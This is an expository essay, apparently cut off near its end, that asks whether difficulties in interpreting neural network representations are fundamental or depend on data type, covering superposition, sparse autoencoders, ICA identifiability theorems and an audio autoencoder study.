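# Whether interpretability difficulties are fundamental to representation learning or specific to types of data

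## What makes a learned representation hard to interpret

An artificial neural network computes its output through layers of simple numerical units called neurons. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, until the outputs are good enough for some purpose, such as naming the object in a photograph, predicting the next word of a text, or simulating the flow of a fluid. Developers write this procedure but do not choose the weights themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability research tries to find out, after training, what the model has learned.

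Modern interpretability research began with people examining neurons one at a time. Barez and colleagues recount that, around 2014, researchers studying image models found edge detectors in the early layers and detectors of more complex patterns in later ones. Soon afterwards, others found neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and negation. Many other neurons had no such clear meaning. Researchers have since developed better tools, mostly on text and image models, and now apply them to models that control robots or solve physical equations, where they find similar difficulties. These difficulties may arise in any system that learns representations, or they may come from particular types of data or from the way people train and examine the models.

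### Representations, features and polysemantic neurons

When a network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. This list, or vector of activations, is the layer's representation of the input. A layer with 512 neurons, for example, represents the input as 512 numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a text is in French. In *Zoom In*, an essay on image models, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a scalar function of the input, which returns one number measuring how strongly the property is present. Researchers use the word inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses in which a "feature" is a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or a component of a circuit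 (a subnetwork that does some identifiable job), each with its own assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the content, which is the property itself, from the vehicle, which is whatever carries it inside the network. This distinction is useful because most disputes about interpretability concern whether a given vehicle carries a given content.

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron for each feature, and networks sometimes have it. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves of one orientation and to little else. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated properties, is called polysemantic. Images optimised to excite it as much as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate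 things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Text models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap. The features' values stay readable as long as few features are active at once, because the overlaps then rarely cause confusion.

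Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car neuron, while the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. But polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample in which two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, yet the two feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back gives each feature its own neuron again. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore does not measure superposition, whatever the type of data.

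### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie along directions that don't match any single neuron, researchers have to find those directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the first network's recorded activations without changing the first network's weights.

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b). Each row of W_enc acts as a template, and multiplying it with x gives a score for how well x matches. The vector b shifts the scores, and σ, usually the ReLU function, turns negative scores into zero. The result is a list of unit values, normally much longer than x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec, a weighted sum of directions, one per unit, plus a constant. These directions are the columns of W_dec and together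 form the dictionary, whose size is the number of units. Bricken and colleagues examined most closely a dictionary of 4,096 units for a layer of 512 neurons, trained on eight billion activation vectors.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute unit values)

The reconstruction term preserves information, and the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, pushes most units to zero on any given input. Both terms are needed. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies the method to a network that solves physical equations, notes that without the reconstruction term the encoder could set every unit to zero. Training could also lower the penalty by shrinking all the unit values and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or setting more units to zero. To prevent this, *PhysSAE* resets the columns to length one after every training step.

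Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty, which has the side effect of shrinking all unit values towards zero. Their encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. By choosing k, the analyst directly sets L0, the average number of active units per token, image patch or audio frame, instead of tuning λ until L0 looks right.

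Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features. The first neuron represents "French text", and the second represents "mentions a dog" with positive values and "contains computer code" with negative values. An input with French at 0.5, a dog at 1.0 and no code gives x = (0.5, 1.0). Suppose also that the autoencoder has three units with templates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), uses the same vectors as dictionary directions, and has no constants. The scores are 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The ReLU turns the last into 0, so the unit values (0.5, 1.0, 0) match the true features. The decoder returns (0.5, 1.0), so the reconstruction error is zero. Two units are active, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.15. With k = 1 and no penalty, only the dog unit would stay active, the reconstruction would be (0, 1.0), and the error would be 0.25.

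If computer code is also active at 0.8, the true values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the second neuron's value is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The example comes from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with names added for the features. The dog feature has shrunk to a fifth of its true value and the code feature has vanished, yet the reconstruction is perfect. The true values would also reconstruct x perfectly, but their penalty would be 0.23, against 0.07 for the wrong ones, so the wrong values give a lower loss. Cui and colleagues prove that, for certain arrangements of the feature directions, an optimal autoencoder has this defect in general, and that it recovers the true features only when they are so sparse that hardly any two are active together.

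Researchers have used the method at scale despite these problems. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million units on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute, so even a dictionary of that size leaves out much of what the model uses.

### Probes and steering

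A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict a property named in advance. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a large set of such probes without labels.

A good probe score shows that the information is present but, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, not that the model uses it. The information can also be present when a linear probe scores badly. Shi and colleagues give the example of two independent on-or-off features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear probe explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU reads both almost perfectly when they are rare, because it errs only when both are on. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) left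 one part of a robot-control model out of its analysis because a linear probe recovered only 7 of 21 concepts there. That is a fair reason to look elsewhere first, but the other 14 concepts could be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

Steering means changing a model's output by adding to or scaling a feature inside it. Unlike a probe, which tests only whether a feature is present, steering tests whether the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues studied a unit that seemed to represent Arabic script. They gave the model a list of numbers to continue, held the unit at its highest observed value, and found that the effect on the output was consistent with their interpretation.

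### Four difficulties

A single neuron can respond to several features, which makes its connections hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one connection amounts to 25 that can't be considered separately. A search of individual neurons can also miss a feature entirely. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among the twenty inputs that activated them most. They found only one, and only one of its twenty inputs was Arabic. The direction of their Arabic-script unit drew noticeably on 27 neurons.

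A sparse autoencoder may avoid this problem, but its decomposition is not unique. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a unit for "scientist" in a small dictionary splits into units for Einstein, Turing and others in a larger one. The training loss does not determine which of these is the model's own feature. Gao and colleagues remark that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active unit could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a unit for every possible vector, but would be uninformative. The number of units active at once (L0) also matters. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that when analysts set L0 too low, single units represent mixtures of correlated features, so steering with one of them moves several features at once. These practical choices raise the mathematical question of whether the data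 determine the true features at all.

A concept may not correspond to a single direction. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 do not quite fit this assumption. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing as its neighbour started, so that the family of detectors together covered the full circle. Each detector is a direction, but the curve's orientation, which is presumably the concept a person would name, is represented by the whole family.

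Finally, it is often impossible to confirm what a feature means. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic grader gives the description "fires on the word stop" a high score because it covers every case in which the feature fires, but the description is wrong because it also covers many cases in which the feature doesn't fire. Bricken and colleagues could check the Arabic-script unit independently, since a character's encoding shows which script it belongs to. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the unit was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. They say that they picked such cases because they were easy, and that text about fantasy games, for example, has no such test. People can at least read that text, but *Sparse but Wrong* notes that for models of biology or chemistry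 there may be no labelled examples to test against.

High evaluation scores are also weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

People who call these difficulties fundamental may mean quite different things by it, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

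Calling a difficulty fundamental may mean that it is provable for any learner, as some facts of geometry are. If a layer stores d features along unit-length directions in m dimensions, with d larger than m, then the squared overlaps between different directions, counting each pair twice, add up to at least d(d − m)/m, whatever the data or training method. For five features in two dimensions, this minimum is 7.5. The theorem does not show that any actual network stores more features than it has dimensions. The theorem of Cui and colleagues about imperfect recovery applies, under stated assumptions, to a tool rather than to learning itself.

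A weaker claim is that we should expect the difficulty under common training conditions. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features that each predict a different next token. The model is trained with cross-entropy, the standard objective for language models, which penalises it for giving the right answer a low probability. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model gets that case right and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. Under a squared-error objective, it need not do so. This source of polysemantic neurons is thus general across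 data types but avoidable, since it depends on the objective.

"Fundamental" may also mean only that people have found a property everywhere they have looked so far. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every serious vision model they examined carefully, but they called their evidence for such regularities anecdotal. Because they examined only vision models, even perfectly consistent results would not show whether the same regularities appear in models of text or sound.

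### Data type and what varies with it

It is hard to tell whether data type matters by comparing a text model with an image model or a fluid model, because such models seldom differ only in their data. They usually differ in objective and architecture, and often in size. They also differ in what counts as one token, which may be a fragment of a word, a patch of an image, a slice of sound, or a point on a simulation mesh. The choice of token affects what the features look like. For example, in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, some Arabic letters take up two tokens, and the Arabic-script unit typically fires only on the second.

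How interpretable a representation appears can also depend on the settings of the sparse autoencoder, which vary between studies. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* set its sparsity penalty to keep about 50 units active at a time, or about 80 for part of one model, because a single penalty gave very different results from layer to layer. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), which studied a model of fluid flow, used 1,024 units for a layer of 128 dimensions and reports that about 87.6% of the values were zero, which leaves about 127 active units, or nearly one per dimension. Gao and colleagues found that as the number of active units (L0) approaches the number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial and the usual trends in quality break down. If the units in the fluid model turned out harder to interpret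 than those in a text model, one would therefore need to try a sparser autoencoder before attributing the difference to the fluid data.

There are three views on why learned representations are hard to interpret. The general view is that the difficulties come from representation learning itself, so any network that learns to compress a complex world into a limited number of dimensions will have them. The data-specific view is that they depend on the type of data, because text, images, sound and physical measurements differ in how their properties are built and in how well people can name them. The training-and-tools view is that they come mainly from objectives, architectures and interpretability methods, which people chose and could change.

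## The view that the difficulties belong to representation learning itself

One argument for the general view applies to any type of data. Suppose that a few underlying factors generate every observation, as a lamp's position and brightness might generate photographs of it. Someone who examines a network trained on such photographs hopes to find these factors in its representation, ideally one per neuron or at least one per direction. But the network receives only the photographs. If quite different sets of factors would produce exactly the same collection of photographs, nothing in it favours the set that a person would recognise, and the network may learn any of them. The same would be true of sound or protein sequences, so the difficulty would belong to representation learning itself.

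Statisticians call factors identifiable if the distribution of the data determines them, apart from harmless choices such as their order and units. The argument depends on factors being non-identifiable in general, which mathematicians have proved under stated conditions. It also assumes, less securely, that the network has only separate observations to learn from and that a representation is hard to interpret if it doesn't match the factors.

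### Factors that a rotation hides

Much of the theory comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals. Suppose two people talk at once and two microphones each pick up a different weighted sum of their voices. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) writes such recordings as X = AZ + μ, where Z holds the voices (the sources), A the weights and μ a constant. ICA estimates A and Z from X alone, assuming the sources are statistically independent, which means that the value of one carries no information about the other. It can't determine the order of the voices in Z or how loud each one was, since doubling a voice and halving its weights gives the same recording. If A is invertible and at most one source has a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), these are the only ambiguities.

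The exception for Gaussian sources is the simplest case of non-identifiability. Let z₁ and z₂ be two independent standard Gaussians, for instance the lamp's position and brightness in suitable units. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is perfectly round. Now rotate it by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

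Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are again two independent standard Gaussians. We therefore cannot tell from any amount of data whether the factors are position and brightness or these two mixtures of them, and the same is true for a rotation by any other angle.

Other distributions make the rotation detectable. For example, if two fair coins with values +1 and −1 replace the Gaussians, the same rotation produces two variables that each take the values −√2, 0 and √2. Whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero, so they are dependent even though they are uncorrelated. ICA algorithms often exploit the fact that mixtures look more Gaussian than the original variables. One measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable with mean zero and variance one.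 It is 1 for a coin, 2 for the mixture of two coins and 3 for a Gaussian, so an algorithm that looks for the directions with kurtosis furthest from 3 recovers the coins.

### Nonlinear mixtures

A photograph is not a weighted sum of position and brightness, so nonlinear ICA replaces the matrix A with an arbitrary smooth, invertible function, X = f(Z). The sources are then no longer identifiable, even if they are non-Gaussian. As Forré recounts, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that any data with a positive density can be written as a function of independent components in infinitely many ways.

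Their proof uses a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s. For data on people's heights and weights, the first component could be a person's height percentile, and the second the person's weight percentile among people of exactly that height. The two are independent, because all weight percentiles are equally likely at every height, and together they determine the person's height and weight exactly. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), which restates the proof, describes the procedure as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, in which each new vector keeps only what the earlier ones do not already account for. Beginning with weight instead of height gives a different pair of components that are also independent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) points out that the construction can also begin with a transformation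 of the data, such as body mass index, so any such quantity could pass for an independent component.

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a second family of false solutions, which uses transformations that leave the distribution of the sources unchanged. For example, points spread evenly over a square stay evenly spread if a disc in the middle is twisted, with the twist fading to nothing at the rim. But almost every point inside the disc now has two new coordinates, each of which depends on both old ones. Finding independent components is therefore no longer the same as finding the sources, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) stresses.

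Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) brought this result to modern representation learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one factor of the data changes only one number in the representation. They proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions mix all of the factors with one another but leave their joint distribution unchanged.

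In the proof, each of these functions turns the factors into Gaussians, rotates them and turns them back. Suppose a lamp's position and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Position 0.5 and brightness 0.9 become the pair (0, 1.28), because half of a standard Gaussian's values lie below 0 and 90% lie below 1.28. Rotating by 45 degrees gives (−0.91, 0.91), and turning these values back into percentiles gives (0.18, 0.82). If the lamp dims to 0.5 without moving, the Gaussian pair becomes (0, 0), which the rotation doesn't change, and the new coordinates are (0.5, 0.5). A change in brightness alone has therefore changed both coordinates. The new coordinates are still independent and uniform, as position and brightness were, because the rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged.

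For any process that makes photographs from position and brightness, another process can make the same photographs by starting from a scrambled version of those coordinates and unscrambling them first. A representation that is disentangled for one process is entangled for the other, and a learner cannot tell from the photographs alone which process made them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this result holds even with infinite data, where a simple method with labels, such as classifying each input by its nearest neighbours, would succeed. The proof covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, says a similar result should hold for dependent ones.

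Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to test existing methods. All were variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a few numbers (ten in this study) and reconstruct the input from them. Such models often assume Gaussian factors, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* points out that this assumption brings back even the rotation problem of linear ICA. The study compared six training objectives meant to encourage disentanglement. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the objective and the strength of its regularisation together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest. No score that can be computed without the true factors reliably identified the good runs. One would expect this if the data do not determine the factors, although unreliable optimisation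 could also make results depend on the seed. All seven data sets consisted of images, and four were versions of the same set of simple shapes, so the study can't show whether other types of data behave the same way.

### Structure that restores identifiability

The theorems treat the data as separate observations with no information about how they relate to one another. Many data sets contain more than that. Suppose that the photographs of the lamp are the frames of a film, in which the position drifts slowly while the brightness flickers. Let both factors again be independent Gaussians with variance one, with a correlation between successive frames of 0.9 for position and 0.1 for brightness. Within a single frame, the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are as uncorrelated as the true factors, so the rotation is still invisible. But the covariance between u₁ in one frame and u₂ in the frame before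 is

½(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

whereas for the true factors it is 0. For a rotation by any angle θ, it is ½ sin 2θ × (0.9 − 0.1), which vanishes only at multiples of 90 degrees, and those rotations merely swap the factors or flip their signs. The order of the frames therefore picks out the right rotation. If someone shuffles the frames, the covariance of 0.4 disappears and the factors are once more unidentifiable, although every frame is still there. Order alone is not enough, however. If both factors had a correlation of 0.5 between frames, the covariance would be zero at every angle.

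This example is linear, but similar results hold for nonlinear mixtures. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains why time helps. Independence of the sources at a single moment constrains the mixing function too weakly, so the paper works with whole signals. Hyvärinen and Morioka gave the first rigorous identifiability result for nonlinear ICA in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016). They cut a time series into segments and train a network to recognise which segment an observation comes from, which is possible only if the statistics of the sources change from segment to segment. Linear ICA on the network's representation then recovers each source up to a transformation of that source alone. In 2017 they proved a result for sources that depend on their own past, a case closer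 to the film of the lamp.

Khemakhem and colleagues unified these results in 2020. Their condition, as Forré summarises it, requires an observed extra variable, such as a time index, a segment label or an experimental condition. The sources must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must vary sufficiently with it. According to Wu's *Beyond ICA* (2026), these methods need more than 2d segments or conditions for d Gaussian sources, so more than twenty for ten sources. Wu proves that, for networks made of linear pieces, unlabelled clusters in the distribution of the factors can take the place of the observed variable, and that two clusters are generally enough. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly.

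Other results restrict how the factors produce the data. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that the factors can be identified without an extra variable if each influences only some of the observed variables, in a suitable pattern. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also drop the assumption of statistical independence. In their simplest case, each factor of an image changes its own set of pixels, and a weaker version allows overlaps caused by shadows and partly hidden objects. Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, object that every factor may affect every observed variable. They instead require the factors to influence the variables in sufficiently different ways, which requires at least twice as many variables as factors. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* requires the influences of different factors to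 be at right angles. This rules out Darmois's solutions, but Forré notes that nobody has shown that it makes the factors fully identifiable.

These results limit the general view. A learner still needs some assumption beyond the observations, whatever the type of data, but Locatello and colleagues emphasise that the assumption must also fit the data, or the learner will settle consistently on the wrong factors. For example, separate objects on a table may well change separate pixels, whereas two voices in a recording add up in the same samples. A film also has an order that a collection of unrelated photographs lacks. So even the most general theorem in this field has a condition that only some data satisfy. Sparse autoencoders rely on a similar assumption when they favour directions in which few units are active at once.

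### Consistent representations and correct ones

A network might learn the same two numbers in every training run even if they aren't the lamp's position and brightness. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the model yields the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the factors that generated the data, again up to a simple transformation. Both definitions allow a small error, ε. They compare a representation that has only the first property to a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. With enough data, every fit gives the same line, but none gives the curve.

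Statistical identifiability requires much less of the data. In 2021, Roeder and colleagues proved that classifiers and language models, if trained perfectly on infinite data, always have the same last-layer representation up to a linear transformation. Nelson and colleagues extend this to earlier layers and to autoencoders. Their argument applies when two trained models compute the same outputs and, in each model, the map from some layer to the output is invertible and turns a small step in the representation into a step of nearly the same length in the output. Going from the first model's representation to the shared output, and then back to the second model's representation, therefore also nearly preserves distances. The only maps that preserve distances exactly are rotations, reflections, shifts and their combinations, so the two representations must be nearly the same up to one of these.

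In this theorem, 1 + L bounds how much the map to the output stretches or shrinks small distances, and the error ε is at most √(2L + L²) times constants that don't depend on the model. This bound is zero when there is no distortion (L = 0) but grows quickly, since a distortion of 1% makes the square root 0.14 and 10% makes it 0.46. Nelson and colleagues concede that this distortion is hard to measure in real networks. They argue that common training techniques keep it small, and leave finite data and imperfect training to future work.

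A limit on distortion excludes many of the false solutions of nonlinear ICA, because they generally stretch some regions and squeeze others, but it can't exclude rotations, which preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues therefore apply linear ICA to the finished representation. They first whiten it, transforming it linearly so that its variance is one in every direction, and then use ICA to find the rotation. If this works, only the order and signs of the axes remain arbitrary. ICA can't distinguish between rotations of Gaussian components, however. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that if the data don't come from a linear mixture of independent components, linear ICA may have no such components to find.

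They tested the theory on pairs of independently trained models. In small autoencoders for handwritten digits, they limited the distortion through their choice of activation function, and the two representations agreed more closely when the distortion was lower. That limit is infinite for the standard ReLU function, so it provides no guarantee for ordinary ReLU networks.

For larger models, the distance between two training runs is the average distance between corresponding representations, as a fraction of the width of the representation space. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, this distance was 0.219 after the best one-to-one matching of neurons and 0.150 after the best rotation. ICA, which wasn't given the right rotation, reduced the distance to 0.202, closing 25% of the gap between matching and rotation. It closed 40% for two ResNet-18 image classifiers and nearly 60%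 for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. The axes that ICA finds are partly shared between runs, but much of the ambiguity remains. These models differ in objective and architecture as well as in data, so the lower figure for the language model can't be attributed to text.

Structural identifiability needs stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly, and the process that generates the data must barely distort distances. A white square sliding across a black image meets this last condition because each step of a given length changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. A growing square meets it less well because the number of pixels that change depends on its current size.

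Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders on four image data sets and measured modularity, the degree to which each learned number encodes only one factor. ICA raised modularity from 0.34 to 0.79 on a set of simple computer-generated shapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on images of a real robot. The average over the four sets was 0.65, against 0.59 for β-VAE, a model designed for disentanglement. They selected the best models using the true factors, so these figures show what the method can achieve rather than what someone without labels would get. The difference between the shapes and the robot would be expected if success depends on how well the data meet the theorem's conditions, although four data sets cannot establish this.

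Their last experiment used a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. These images vary with biology and with technical accidents, such as which plate a cell was on. They trained a classifier to detect whether an experimenter had altered a particular gene, and scored it on plates it had not seen. For the gene EIF3H, the score was 0.682 with the original representation, 0.724 after whitening and 0.749 after ICA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For all six genes, ICA scored higher than whitening, by between 0.004 and 0.025, and higher than a random rotation of the whitened representation. Since a rotation neither adds nor removes information, the difference between ICA and the random rotation must come from the choice of axes. The gains are small, but the method worked on real data whose factors nobody had labelled in advance.

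### Unidentifiable factors and unreadable networks

None of these theorems shows that trained networks are unreadable in practice. Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may be feasible for real data with suitable structure, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* adds that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. Their theorem proves that scrambled solutions exist and fit the data equally well, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to reach one. It also applies only to learning from unlabelled observations, whereas many networks learn from labels, which carry information about some of the factors.

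A scrambled representation also loses no information. Anyone who knows the three steps can recover the lamp's position of 0.5 and brightness of 0.9 from the coordinates (0.18, 0.82). In the Gaussian example, a linear probe is enough, since the position is (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and someone with labelled photographs could train such a probe without knowing the rotation. Non-identifiability makes it hard to discover factors that nobody has named in advance. This is a problem for interpretability because a sparse autoencoder, much like the learner in the theorem, must identify which directions matter from a large sample of activation vectors.

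People who study a network also have evidence that the learner in the theorem lacks, because they can inspect the network's weights and change its activations to see how the output changes. They also ask a different question, which is what the network computes, whether or not this matches the factors that produced the data. If a network used the sum and difference of position and brightness, a correct account of it would describe the sum and difference, even if they seem unnatural. Structural identifiability would make that account easier to understand, but the account can be true without it.

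Superposition is a second possible general cause of difficulty, and solving the rotation problem would not remove it. Forré notes that when there are more sources than observed dimensions, the mixing matrix A has no inverse that would turn an observation back into the sources' values, so the sources may be impossible to recover even if A can be identified.

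## The view that the difficulties depend on the type of data

The identifiability theorems allow the type of data to matter, because only some data has the structure that makes factors recoverable. The data-specific view is stronger. It holds that the type of data largely determines how hard a network's representations are to interpret, even if networks mix and compress properties whatever they learn from. Text would then be the easy case, because its tokens are already words or parts of words, people have names for most of what it describes, and a single token probably involves only a few of the properties that a model represents. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders mostly on text, so these advantages may explain some of the method's success. If so, the method should work less well on sound and images because of differences in the signal.

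### How the signal could make a difference

One reason the difficulties might depend on the type of data is that text is discrete, while images and sound are continuous. A sentence either contains the word "dog" or it doesn't, and a unit can represent this by being on or off. A continuous property like loudness can still be represented by how strongly a single unit activates, but orientation can take a whole family of units, like the curve detectors in InceptionV1. An autoencoder then has no natural number of units to divide orientation into. Language models also have a fixed vocabulary, so an analyst can check which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce. Image models have no standard dictionary of this kind, as Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prisma*, which presents a toolkit for studying image and video models.

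The number of properties present at once may matter more. A moment of recorded speech contains a vowel, but also the speaker's accent and mood, the echo of the room and any noise in the background. To see why this could be a problem, suppose that a layer has 768 dimensions and that its feature directions are random vectors of length one. The squared overlap between two such directions is then 1/768 on average. If k features are active, all with strength one, and an analyst reads one of them by projecting the activation vector onto its direction, the other k − 1 features add noise with a standard deviation of about

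√((k − 1)/768)

The noise is 0.16 times as large as a feature when 20 features are active, but 0.81 times as large when 500 are. But a network doesn't have to represent everything in the signal, so a dense signal doesn't always produce a dense representation.

Neighbouring samples of sound or images also tend to be alike. The speech models discussed below produce 50 activation vectors, or frames, per second, so a vowel that lasts a fifth of a second fills ten frames with nearly the same sound. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each frame separately, and nothing in its loss encourages it to use the same units for all ten. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a related redundancy in models that handle both images and text, where one cluster of image tokens is larger than all the others combined. These tokens lie far from any text embedding and may contribute little to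 meaning. Redundancy does harm mainly when the tool ignores it, and it can also be an advantage. The lamp's position was identifiable because it drifted slowly from frame to frame.

Finally, text and images are split into tokens differently. Text tokenisers produce pieces that often coincide with words, while image models usually cut a picture along a fixed grid, so one patch may contain a dog's ear, part of a fence and some grass. Larger patches would probably raise L0 even for the same pictures. The developer chooses the patch size, but images lack the obvious places to cut that text has.

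### Erasing a vowel

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, report some of the most striking numbers in favour of the data-specific view. They trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper learned from labelled recordings to transcribe speech and perform related tasks, while HuBERT learned to predict labels assigned by an earlier version of the model to hidden stretches of sound. Each autoencoder had 6,144 units, with 50 active per frame on average, and was trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

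Aparin and colleagues tested how widely the autoencoders spread a concept, using recordings of five people pronouncing the letters of the alphabet. They ranked the units by how well each one distinguished "A" from the other vowels, removed them in that order, and retrained a classifier after each removal. The classifier could still recognise "A" until they had removed about 1,152 units, or 19% of the total. It could recognise the other vowels until more than 27% of the units were gone, so the removal was at least partly selective. To erase information about a speaker's accent, they had to remove about 2,000 units. For comparison, they cite work on text by Farrell and colleagues, in which removing tens of units was enough to erase concepts such as gender or occupation. Aparin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater redundancy in audio and to the way phonetic information is distributed.

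However, the number of units depends heavily on the classifier. The figure of 1,152 comes from a classifier without regularisation, which can use very large weights to amplify faint traces of the vowel. With standard regularisation, 160 to 400 units were enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the unregularised classifier as the stricter test, but they acknowledge that it was numerically unstable because there were more units than training recordings. They also found that one or two units were enough to recognise a vowel accurately, so the concept is easy to find even though many other units carry traces of it.

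The comparison with text is also weak because the model, the training objective, the autoencoder and the concept all differ. A vowel is a small part of the signal, whereas an occupation is something a text is about. A letter of the alphabet might be a fairer counterpart to the vowel, and erasing every trace of the letter "a" from a language model could well take hundreds of units too.

Another comparison with text in the same study supports the opposite conclusion. Aparin and colleagues counted duplicates, which are units active on much the same inputs as another unit in the same dictionary. Duplicates made up between 0.4% and 13% of the audio units at the layers they list, measured on speech, compared with between 17% and 48% of the units in published dictionaries for Gemma 2, a language model. The text dictionaries were larger, which may explain some of the difference, but the figures don't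 suggest that audio dictionaries are unusually redundant.

Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec, a model that compresses sound and rebuilds it, but left it out because its representation was not sparse enough. The autoencoder had about as many units that were ever active as the layer had dimensions, so it had hardly expanded the representation. Leaving EnCodec out may make audio look easier to interpret than it is. But EnCodec processes the same type of data as Whisper and HuBERT, so sound alone can't explain the failure, and EnCodec's objective or architecture must have contributed.

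According to the study's abstract, over 50% of the features remain consistent across random seeds. Aparin and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same HuBERT layer with different seeds, and counted two features as a match if both were active on more than half of the frames on which either was active. They also looked for matches between HuBERT and Whisper.

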